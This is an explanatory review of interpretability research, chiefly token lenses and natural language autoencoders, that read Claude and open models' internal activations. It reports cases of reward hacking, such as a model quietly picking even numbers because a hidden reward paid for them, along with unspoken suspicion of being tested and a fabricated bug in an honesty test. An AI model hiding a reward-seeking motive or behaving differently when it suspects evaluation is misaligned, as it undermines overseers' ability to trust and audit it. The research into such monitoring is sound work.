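A plain copy of the model produces nonsense at first, because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. At this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

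Then both parts train together. The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate comes to the original. The reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style. The share rises to between 60 and 80 per cent for the three Claude models in the paper.

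The share is far above the oracle lens's 31 per cent, but it is measured in ordinary coordinates, with a much longer text and a reconstructor that can return any vector. Describing the input also raises the share. Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries from the text alone, and they already achieved about half of the final share. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It explained 64 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for an NLA that received the activations at 12 positions. A description can therefore achieve a high share by doing little more than identifying the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that the reconstruction test does not depend on whether the explanation is right.

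### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Better evidence comes from editing a description and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. The edit doesn't name any number, so it can't have worked by promoting the answer's own token. However, the behaviour is fragile and apparently doesn't replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

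A similar edit, which changed a planned rhyme from *rabbit* to *mouse*, worked about half the time. This is weaker evidence that the description captured a plan, because the edited word was also the output.

The descriptions can also contain suspicions that don't appear in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4 per cent of transcripts from real coding sessions, two conversations that were both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations they flagged more than 5 per cent, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. One token in 50 is enough for a flag, so the rates can be used to compare conditions,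 but not to measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions contain anything that the model can't report itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore revealed knowledge that ordinary questions did not. Neither longer training nor a better design improved results on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

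### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the source text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identifies the topic as a person's real name but gives the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

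Joint training can encourage this. Suppose the verbaliser starts to name a certain king whenever a text is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that the name signals Korean history, so the description earns a good reward even if the king never appears in the text. In the extreme case, the two parts could develop a code that human readers would not understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks:

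- *Hidden codes.* Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the share of variance only slightly. This makes a code that depends on exact wording unlikely, but a misleading name could survive all three changes.
- *Themes and details.* Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text.
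- *Removing claims.* Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.
- *Repetition.* Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training runs, which they took as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage fabrication. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, even though the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims.

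The judge compared each claim with the source text, so it could have marked a correct description of an unspoken thought as unsupported, and these percentages therefore aren't rates of falsehood. Given the percentages, though, a detail can't be trusted just because it appears in a description. Other sources of error are unrelated to the reward. Lek and colleagues report that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that descriptions can reflect information already stored in the verbaliser. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

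*Activation oracles*, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation, can also give made-up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main problems.

### Attempts to reduce invention

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm. Fifty more training steps with this reward made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by producing vague descriptions.

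Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Some useful information doesn't improve a reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess is no better than before. In their *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to tell that the activation points right. With this reward, 61 to 73 per cent of claims were still unsupported in the three open models, compared with 78 to 84 per cent with the ordinary reward, and the descriptions were about as useful.

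The oracle lens uses a frozen reconstructor, which fixes each phrase's direction before the oracle starts to learn. The oracle therefore can't give a false phrase a new private meaning, and an invented phrase is rewarded only if its direction already helps to rebuild the activation. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this makes invention less likely than in NLAs, but they did not measure it. A false phrase can still be rewarded if its direction is nearly the same as a true one's, as might happen with *TypeError* and *RuntimeError*. The oracle could also learn to exploit phrases for which the frozen reconstructor gives poor directions.

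The closest thing to an independent test is *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026), also by agu18dec, which applies an open oracle lens to Qwen3.6-27B. The test uses short buggy programs. The model can predict their output and can explain the bug when asked, but it rarely or never criticises them unprompted. The lens reads one activation at the end of each file, ten times. It also reads 24 closely matched correct programs for comparison.

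In one program, a shop starts with 10 items and ships three orders of 4, which leaves a stock of −2. The code contains no negative numbers, yet nine of the ten readings contained a negative result. The logit lens also listed *Negative* at this position, while the J-lens showed only white space and an end-of-text marker. The false alarm rate on the correct programs was 0.5 per cent.

But the lens missed most bugs. It never detected a battery level of 104 per cent or a discount that the code applied twice. No reading for any program explained why the code was wrong, as *delete keys while iterating* does in Anthropic's example. Some details were also wrong, despite the low false-alarm rate. The test counted readings of −3 and −7 as successes for the shop whose stock was −2, and one reading of the corrected program gave 6 when the answer was 2.

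## Mental arithmetic and other composed operations

The shop's stock of −2 is the result of a calculation, and a reading that contains the result doesn't show how the model calculated it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines this problem using the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. Claude models answer 49 without writing down any steps, so the steps have to take place inside the network.

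### Intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to track the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the end of the prompt in Claude Opus 4.5. None of the three ranks high in the first third of the network. They then rise together until about layer 71, where 21, the first result, reaches the top rank. The second, 42, reaches it about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers checked this order without the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result was a number other than 21, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This changed the answer around layer 71 but not earlier or later. The same procedure for 42 worked around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls this significant support because the directions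 don't come from the lens. It also warns that the paper samples only some of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

Intermediate results also appear in open models, even with the simpler logit lens. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested LLaMA 3.2 3B on 4,401 arithmetic prompts. In about 64 per cent of them, the intermediate result became the top token at some layer, always after a feed-forward block and not after attention. Switching off attention in single layers made the intermediate result appear less often, so attention probably gathers the operands and the feed-forward layers compute the result.

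But a correct answer doesn't always come with a readable intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 3B two-step tasks, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. They analysed only cases where the model could do each step separately. The logit lens showed the intermediate result clearly in some tasks and not at all in others. Even adding 10 and adding 100 gave different patterns. Across all tasks, the intermediate result's signal was either strong or almost absent in 82 per cent of examples, and its strength was only weakly related to accuracy.

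The intermediate was less likely to appear in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer's row in the output matrix. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model sometimes computes the answer directly from the input. A second readout method and an intervention gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the logit lens missed an intermediate that was there. A token may therefore be missing from a list because the model never computed the value it represents.

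### How the attribution graph works

Ranks show when a result appears, but not what the model computed it from. For this, Gurnee and colleagues built an *attribution graph* of the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of a single run of the model. Its nodes stand for parts of the activations, and its edges estimate how much one part contributes to another. They built it in four steps:

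1. Decompose the activation at each layer and position into a few J-lens token directions and a remainder.
2. Make each chosen token direction a node, labelled with its token, and pool everything else at that layer and position in a *remainder node*.
3. Trace each node's weight back one layer with gradients, holding the attention patterns and the scale of the normalisation fixed.
4. Merge nodes from neighbouring layers and for near-equivalent tokens.

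In the usual calculation for such graphs, an edge's strength is the gradient times the source's contribution to the activation. Let $h = c_1v_1 + \dots + c_kv_k + r$ be the earlier activation, where the $v_i$ are the token directions, the $c_i$ are their weights and $r$ is the remainder. If $g$ is the gradient of a later node's weight, then

$$g \cdot h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,(g \cdot v_i) + g \cdot r$$

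Each term in the sum is an edge from a named token, and $g \cdot r$ is the edge from the remainder. If the named tokens contribute 1.5 and the remainder 2.5, the remainder matters more, but we don't learn which parts of it matter.

In the graphs that Gurnee and colleagues built, most of the influence on the output flows through remainder nodes. They expected this because the token part makes up so little of an activation. In the earlier swap experiments, a concept's token part had more effect than its remainder. The two results are compatible because the swaps changed one concept at a time, whereas a remainder node contains everything that the decomposition leaves out. The clamping tests suggested that the remainder can also act through named tokens in later layers.

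The greedy search adds some errors. While a concept is still forming, the search may pick a related token and find the right one only a few layers later. For example, the node for 21 also includes *twent*, 26 and 29.

### Following the sum

At the last position, the graph has nodes for 21, 42 and 49, in the order of the calculation. The node for 42 gets input from 21 and from a node for *doubled*, so the model seems to combine the multiplication and its operand into one operation before applying it. A node for *mult* leads back to the multiplication sign. The 2 itself has no node and contributes only through the remainder at its position.

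The edge from *doubled* to 42 is fairly weak, so the graph alone would be poor evidence that the model uses this operation. Gurnee and colleagues tested it and the other nodes with coordinate swaps at every position in the upper half of the layers:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *doubled* for *tripled* | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
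| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | The implied answer becomes much likelier, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost none |

The two swaps that insert 63 are the most informative. When 63 replaces 21, the model doubles it and adds 7, but when 63 replaces 42, the model only adds 7. If 63 merely pushed the model towards a particular output, both swaps should favour the same answer, so something other than the inserted token must determine which operations the model applies. The layer at which 63 appears is a likely candidate, since 21 and 42 peak at different depths in Opus 4.5.

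The first addition, 4 + 17, is visible only through its result. The 21 node gets some input from a node for *seventeen* and from the remainder at the position of the 17, but none from the 4. Because swapping either operand had almost no effect, the paper concludes that this addition takes place outside J-space. That may be right, but the swaps began only halfway through the network, which would be too late to have an effect if the model had already read the operands by then.

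The final addition is partly visible. The 49 node gets input from 42 and from the remainder at the position of the 7. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model may partly fuse "+7" into one operation, as it does with "×2". No single token means "add 7", although English has the word "doubled" for "×2".

### What happens inside an addition

The steps within an addition may not correspond to individual numbers. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to read features that Anthropic researchers had earlier found in two-digit addition. These features come from transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time. One feature is active when both operands fall within certain ranges, and it promotes a band of numbers around their sum. Another responds to numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and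 it promotes numbers ending in 95. Together, such features can narrow down an answer even though none of them corresponds to an operand or an exact sum. The top token alone would not show the shape of these bands.

Carrying a digit is another part of addition that has no obvious token. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that recovered carries from the activations of Olmo 3 7B. Dalton also tried, in 64 pairs of problems, to make the model continue as if a carry had changed from 0 to 1 or the reverse, but this rarely worked. A method that learns which part of an activation to exchange gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of pairs for the fully trained model. Replacing entire activations at eight tokens never produced that answer. The carry may be spread over several places, the model may not add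 by carrying digits, or, as Dalton notes, the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

Other experiments have successfully controlled numbers by changing many directions together. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studied models that process both text and images, using sums and differences of numbers below 100. Swapping the part of the activation that lies in a learned 22-dimensional subspace made the models write the complete predicted number in 69 to 86 per cent of cases. The subspace has to distinguish many numbers, so a single number may not need all 22 directions. The numbers evidently share a compact code, as the character counts share a curve, and a number's token direction may capture its place in that code only roughly.

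### The binding problem

Suppose a lens lists 4, 17, 2, 7, *plus* and *times*. The list fits both (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49, and (4 + 7) × 2 + 17, which is 39. It names every relevant concept but doesn't show which numbers belong together. This is called the *binding problem*. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout that contains *spider*, *legs* and *eight*. These words could describe one spider with eight legs, as most readers will assume, or eight spiders with no legs.

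Models do keep track of such relations, in more than one way. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine open models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. They replaced the activation at the end of one prompt with the activation from another. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

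The model's answer after the replacement depends on what the activation carries over:

- If it carries the position of the pair in the list, the model looks up the second pair in the original prompt and answers "jam".
- If it carries the name in the question, the model looks up Ann and answers "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the model answers "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups in the list, position determined the answer for the first and last groups but only about 20 per cent of the time in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model combining all three agreed 95 per cent with the language model's predictions. The study did not use the J-lens. If a token list included *Ann* and *pie*, it would not show whether the model was about to output these words or use them to look something up.

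*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention meant to isolate the binding itself in prompts with two pairs. It averages activations separately over many questions about each pair, which should cancel out the particular names and leave a label for each pair. Swapping the labels then tests whether the model gives the other pair's answer, including for names that were not in the average. Splitting such a label into its token part and remainder would show how much of it a lens could read. So far, the closest evidence is the finding in *A Bag of Concepts?* that J-space was no better than a random subspace for identifying roles.

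The attribution graph doesn't solve the binding problem either, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. It can show that information from the position of the 17 reaches the node for 21, but not why the model attended to that position.

### Three different gaps

A token list can thus be incomplete for three reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Gap | Example | What might close it |
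|---|---|---|
| The content has no single-token name | A fused "add 7" | Directions for longer words and phrases |
| The names are there, but not their relations | Which numbers to add before doubling | Phrases that state a relation, or tests of how the model combines the parts |
| The content lies outside the token part | The literal 2, which has a token but no node | Methods that read the remainder |

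If the model has a direction for "add 7", a decomposition into single tokens leaves most of it in the remainder, where it can't be distinguished from content that no phrase could name. Adding a direction for the phrase to the decomposition would distinguish the two. Binding would remain a problem even with a name for every concept, because the order of the layers and the attention patterns may carry part of the binding information, and neither is visible in a single activation.

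### Tokens that name an operation

Besides values, tokens can sometimes name operations, as *doubled* does, and strategies. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to answer with one letter, either repeating its last choice or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens listed *repeat* and *continuation* after a happy outcome, and *switch* and *change* after a sad one. Swapping these tokens' directions reversed the choice in both cases. The lens can also pick up something like a stance. When the researchers started a reply that went against the model's preferences, *BUT* appeared among the lens's readings.

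When the paper's reviewer and their team replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, they found a less expected example in four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens, which they call *interpretative meta-tokens*, appeared after sentences whose genre or context was unclear, including crossword clues, wordplay and tweets. After a line about a marching drummer boy, they appeared at the line break, shortly before *song* or *poem*. When the team added text that made the context clear, the meta-tokens appeared much less and the genre appeared earlier.

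The team tested whether the model uses these directions by subtracting them from its activations while it responded to ambiguous prompts. The model then recognised the context less often, and the drop was larger than in the control. According to the review, the lens normally shows the variables a model stores, but these tokens may show which procedure it is running.

The evidence is preliminary. The tokens could indicate confusion or be a by-product of working out the context, and subtracting a direction can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning. The tokens also appeared fairly often in ordinary chat data, and the team had not established whether the right genre usually follows them. A search for more meta-tokens found some candidates, but none as striking.

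The discovery also depended on Qwen's vocabulary, which has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. The reviewer suspects that models trained mainly on English represent similar operations, but the English phrase "what does it mean" normally takes four tokens.

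## What single-token lenses recover, and where they fall short in tests

A short list of tokens leaves out most of the activation but may be enough for many practical purposes. Someone investigating a model may only want to know which planet it is representing, or whether it represents its situation as a possible test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this use in two ways. The first test compares lenses on prompts where the researchers knew what the model had to work out, and the second gives lens readings to an automated auditor.

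### Finding a known intermediate

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word of the output. One set covers the order of operations in arithmetic. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, later built similar versions of the other five, which give an idea of the task:

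| Set | Example | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | *Mars* |
| Other languages | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | *small* |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up their phones when a woman buys groceries | *fame* |
| Misspelling | "resturant" | *restaurant* |
| Poetry | A first line that ends in "fog" | *dog* |

Gurnee and colleagues picked one position per prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered at $k$ if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They plotted the proportion recovered against the logarithm of $k$ and used the area under the curve as the score. They scaled it so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 1,000, a lens that always ranked the intermediate tenth would score about two thirds.

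The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It was modestly ahead of the logit lens on two-step questions and association, and well ahead on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, probably because it mostly lists the next token, which in those sets is a full stop or a line break.

The logit lens is weak mainly in the earlier layers. On a question with *Mars* as the intermediate step and *red* as the answer, it lists fragments such as *vah* and *valea* below layer 58, where the J-lens already shows *color*. The two lenses' readings converge from about layer 62. In the first third of the network, the logit lens, J-lens and tuned lens all fail to give meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicts the output better than the logit lens there, but only because it adds an offset that is the same for every input.

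To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate from the activations. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing either of the others. This is partly because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. Swapping in the direction for a different intermediate gives better evidence, because a swap succeeds only if the model gives the answer that fits the new intermediate. In Claude models of three sizes, J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses.

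The score counts hits but not false alarms. Ten tokens from each of 25 layers give a reader up to 250 entries to consider. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given word would appear among these entries by chance at most 0.25 per cent of the time, so luck doesn't explain the hits. But an auditor usually doesn't know which entry to look for, as the researchers did.

More importantly, every intermediate in the test is a single-token word. A lens that missed all other content would lose no points, so even a perfect score wouldn't measure how much the lists leave out. The earlier tests showed that the J-lens does far worse on words longer than one token. The ranking of the lenses may also depend on the model, since the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in the GPT-2 replication, though on a different task.

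### Token lists in an automated audit

In the second test, Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigator agent transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and claims about what the model was thinking. The agent, also based on Opus 4.6, had to decide whether each claim was true. It could request a reading at any position in the transcript. Depending on the condition, the reading was the J-lens's top 25 tokens, SAE features, or the paragraphs that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about an activation. A judge gave up to ten points per claim, half for the answer and half for the evidence.

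The test has eighteen claims about six transcripts:

| What the model did | Claims | Token lists compared with NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to blackmail an executive, without mentioning a test | 1 | Comparable |
| Wrote a rhyming couplet | 4 | Comparable |
| Silently replaced a calculator's wrong result with the right one | 4 | Comparable |
| Kept deriving 24 but gave 48 as its answer | 3 | Comparable |
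| Answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Gave an even number, which a reward function paid for, when the user wanted an odd one | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

On the four comparable cases, the agent with token lists did slightly better than the one with descriptions. It also did modestly better than the agent with SAE features on four claims and worse on one. A J-lens reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so matching an NLA on any of these cases is a good result for the lens.

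One of the reward-hacking claims was that the model knew it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected an evaluation. The lists contained *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, which the agent called "suggestive but far from conclusive". That seems fair, because *reward* could appear whether the model is pursuing the reward, has only read the function, or suspects a trap. The claim is about how the model relates the reward to its own answer, and separate words don't express that relation.

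In the Russian case, the NLA findings indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker from the start, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens listed no Russian-specific tokens at those positions, and the agent concluded that there were no such representations.

This answer may have been correct, because the answer key came from the NLA study, where human analysts based their answers on NLA results. If the NLA descriptions invented the early signs of Russian, the agent with token lists lost points for a correct answer. The test also favours NLAs because it asks only about things they had found. It can therefore show that token lists lead to many of the same conclusions as NLA descriptions, but not which method is more accurate when they disagree.

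Two features of the design make the scores harder to interpret. All three agents had a readout tool, so we don't know how many points an agent could earn from the transcript alone. In the case of the two answers, for instance, the model goes back and forth between 24 and 48 in the transcript itself. The J-lens tool also returned only layer 71, to match the NLA study, so the agent couldn't follow its instructions to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers.

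Gurnee and colleagues also compared the two methods on a larger scale. They scored positions by how strongly the J-lens favoured *fictional* and *simulation* over a hundred unrelated words. An NLA-based method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions at the start of the assistant's turns as showing unspoken suspicion of a test. They compared all 198 with 594 unflagged positions, and the flagged position had the higher J-lens score in 85 per cent of the pairs of one flagged and one unflagged position.

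Flagged positions are rare, so even that figure allows many false positives. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread and the sample is representative, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7 per cent of the rest, or roughly 6,500 false positives for 99 correct ones. The score works better for comparing groups of transcripts. When the researchers rewrote eleven sets of evaluation prompts to look like real use, the score fell on all of them, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

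### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The main published improvements address noise. Blank and colleagues suspected that J-lens readings are poor in early layers because errors build up as the derivatives travel backwards through the network. Their R-lens uses the same averaging but changes the derivatives according to three rules:

- *Normalisation.* The R-lens treats the factor by which each normalisation rescales the residual stream as a constant.
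- *Activation functions.* Many feed-forward layers use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so the slope is simply $\sigma(z)$. At $z=-2$, this gives 0.12, whereas the true slope is −0.09.
- *Products.* Gated layers multiply two numbers. If these are 3 and 4, multiplying each number by its derivative credits each with the full product of 12, for a total of 24. The R-lens halves both credits, so they add up to 12.

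These rules take almost no extra compute. But their slope at $z=-2$ has the opposite sign from the true slope, so an R-lens direction is no longer strictly the direction that raises a token's average score fastest. Experiments are needed to determine whether it's a better direction.

Tests compared the R-lens with the J-lens on open models, both dense and mixture-of-experts (which use only part of their network for each token). The R-lens found the intermediate in the top ten more often in every model except the smallest of each type. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed *Japan* at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 14. The R-lens also listed far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers.

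Blank and colleagues then removed the intermediate answer's direction on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. When they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers, the result was the same except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. At least some of the noise in early-layer J-lens readings therefore comes from the lens itself.

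Concepts that the R-lens finds early usually appear later in the J-lens, so the R-lens is mainly useful for showing when a concept arises. There are exceptions, such as at the word "Verona", where the R-lens ranked *Italy* first around layer 5 while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

The *J++ lens* addresses a different source of noise. The J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although some have very noisy derivatives (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). If nine positions each show an effect of 1 and a tenth shows −20, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The method also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out tokens that often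 appear for no good reason.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediates more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) supports discarding part of the average. It found that most of the Jacobian's strength comes from a few pairs of source and target positions, and that keeping only the strongest pairs improved the J-lens on most tasks.

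Neither method removes the one-token limit. Both still produce one matrix per layer and pass the result through the model's output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. A better matrix may move *black* higher on the list, but *blackmail* still has no entry. Gong and colleagues tested their Concept Lens with both the J-lens and the R-lens, and with either one, it has to complete the tokens into longer concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* describes the R-lens as a way to find relations between concepts, but the original R-lens post describes only the changed derivatives, and the lens's readings are still lists of tokens.

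A lens's readings also depend on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text indicate different languages for the same activation. A list of English tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model "thinks in English". The two readings may still mean much the same thing. When the researchers split the output matrix into sparse features, using only the model's weights, the same feature was dominant under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts.

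### Why tokens work at all

It makes sense for a model to store intermediate results where many later circuits can use them, but those results need not resemble words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account may be incomplete, with word-like content being only the part their lens can find. They also consider that word-like representations may really be privileged. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation before output, and most of the input is tokens too. If this is right, they predict, models that can also generate images could develop a visual part of this shared store.

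*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* treats tokens as an approximation of a model's concepts. Its author, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He expects a working memory with a consistent direction for each widely used concept, but thinks it highly unlikely that these concepts match tokens one to one. For example, many models split numbers into digits, yet probably have a direction for twenty-two.

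On this view, token directions work because saying a concept is one of the things a model can do with it. Nanda also suggests that many circuits have to use the same direction for each concept, but that it doesn't matter much which direction it is. If each training update pushes towards a somewhat arbitrary direction, but all of them lean slightly towards the token's output direction, the arbitrary parts cancel over time and the shared part remains.

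The strongest evidence that token directions are privileged is that the rest of the network processes them differently. In Claude, feed-forward layers amplify them and certain attention heads copy them between positions. Blank and colleagues found similar amplification in Qwen3.6-27B, for both J-lens and R-lens directions. The character-count result also fits this view, since number tokens appeared and mattered only when the model had to answer a question about the count.

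Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Removing 176 token directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

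This shows that the new behaviour depended on word-like directions. But the training text was full of such words, so the model may have learned to use those directions even if it could have produced the behaviour another way. On a second test of deception, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement. In a review, Nanda calls the technique "very cool" but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because other theories could have led to the same experiment.

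The argument that single-token lenses are an approximation rests partly on the fact that models seem to use concepts that have no token of their own. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky changed Claude's answer even though the name takes several tokens, which suggests that a concept can be usable without having a single token. Qwen has Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", and Nanda suspects that models without such tokens represent the same operation. If so, that would be further evidence that single-token lenses are an approximation.

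The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache likewise doubt that 25 active tokens amount to 25 separate contents. They suggest that the true content might be closer to a single state of mind. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which also includes Nanda's review.

The evidence counts against a strict version of the privileged view, in which each item in the shared store is a single token. The store could still mainly hold things a model could put into words, at whatever length. A direct test would measure whether later layers also amplify and copy directions for content that has no short name. If they amplified and copied those directions as strongly as token directions, Nanda's account would fit better.

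### What a reader can infer from a list

A token near the top of a list is a good reason to form a hypothesis, but it can rank highly just because the prompt mentions it. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy an unrelated sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt made it the top token somewhere in most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept made this only slightly more common, and telling it not to think about the concept had about the same result as just mentioning it. A listed word that appears in the prompt, or is closely related to it, is therefore weak evidence that the model is reasoning about that word.

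The list also doesn't show what the model is using the concept for. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the *France* direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. In that second task, *France* on the list would have reflected a concept the model was using to avoid saying the word.

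Dalton argues more generally that J-lens readings describe what a state tends to make the model say and aren't evidence that the model uses the information. To test a hypothesis, researchers can remove or swap the direction and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along an unrelated direction. They can also check whether the token disappears in a closely matched prompt where the hypothesis should be false. According to the review, the J-lens is more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

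A concept's absence from the lens's list is harder to interpret. The supplied-answer experiments by Kawada and Kellis show that a list can mislead badly, because the state that decided whether the model adopted the answer lay in the remainder. At the decisive position in Llama 3.1 8B, the lens listed *but*, *incorrectly* and *instead*. The researchers swapped activations between runs in which the model adopted the supplied answer and runs in which it didn't. Swapping only the token part left the adoption rate at 45 to 47 per cent, whether they allowed 5 tokens or 200. Swapping only the remainder cut it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation.

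That clean separation depends on the lens. When Kawada and Kellis split the activations with SAE features instead, both parts had a large effect. Content "outside the token part" is therefore outside one particular set of directions, and a different method may still find it.

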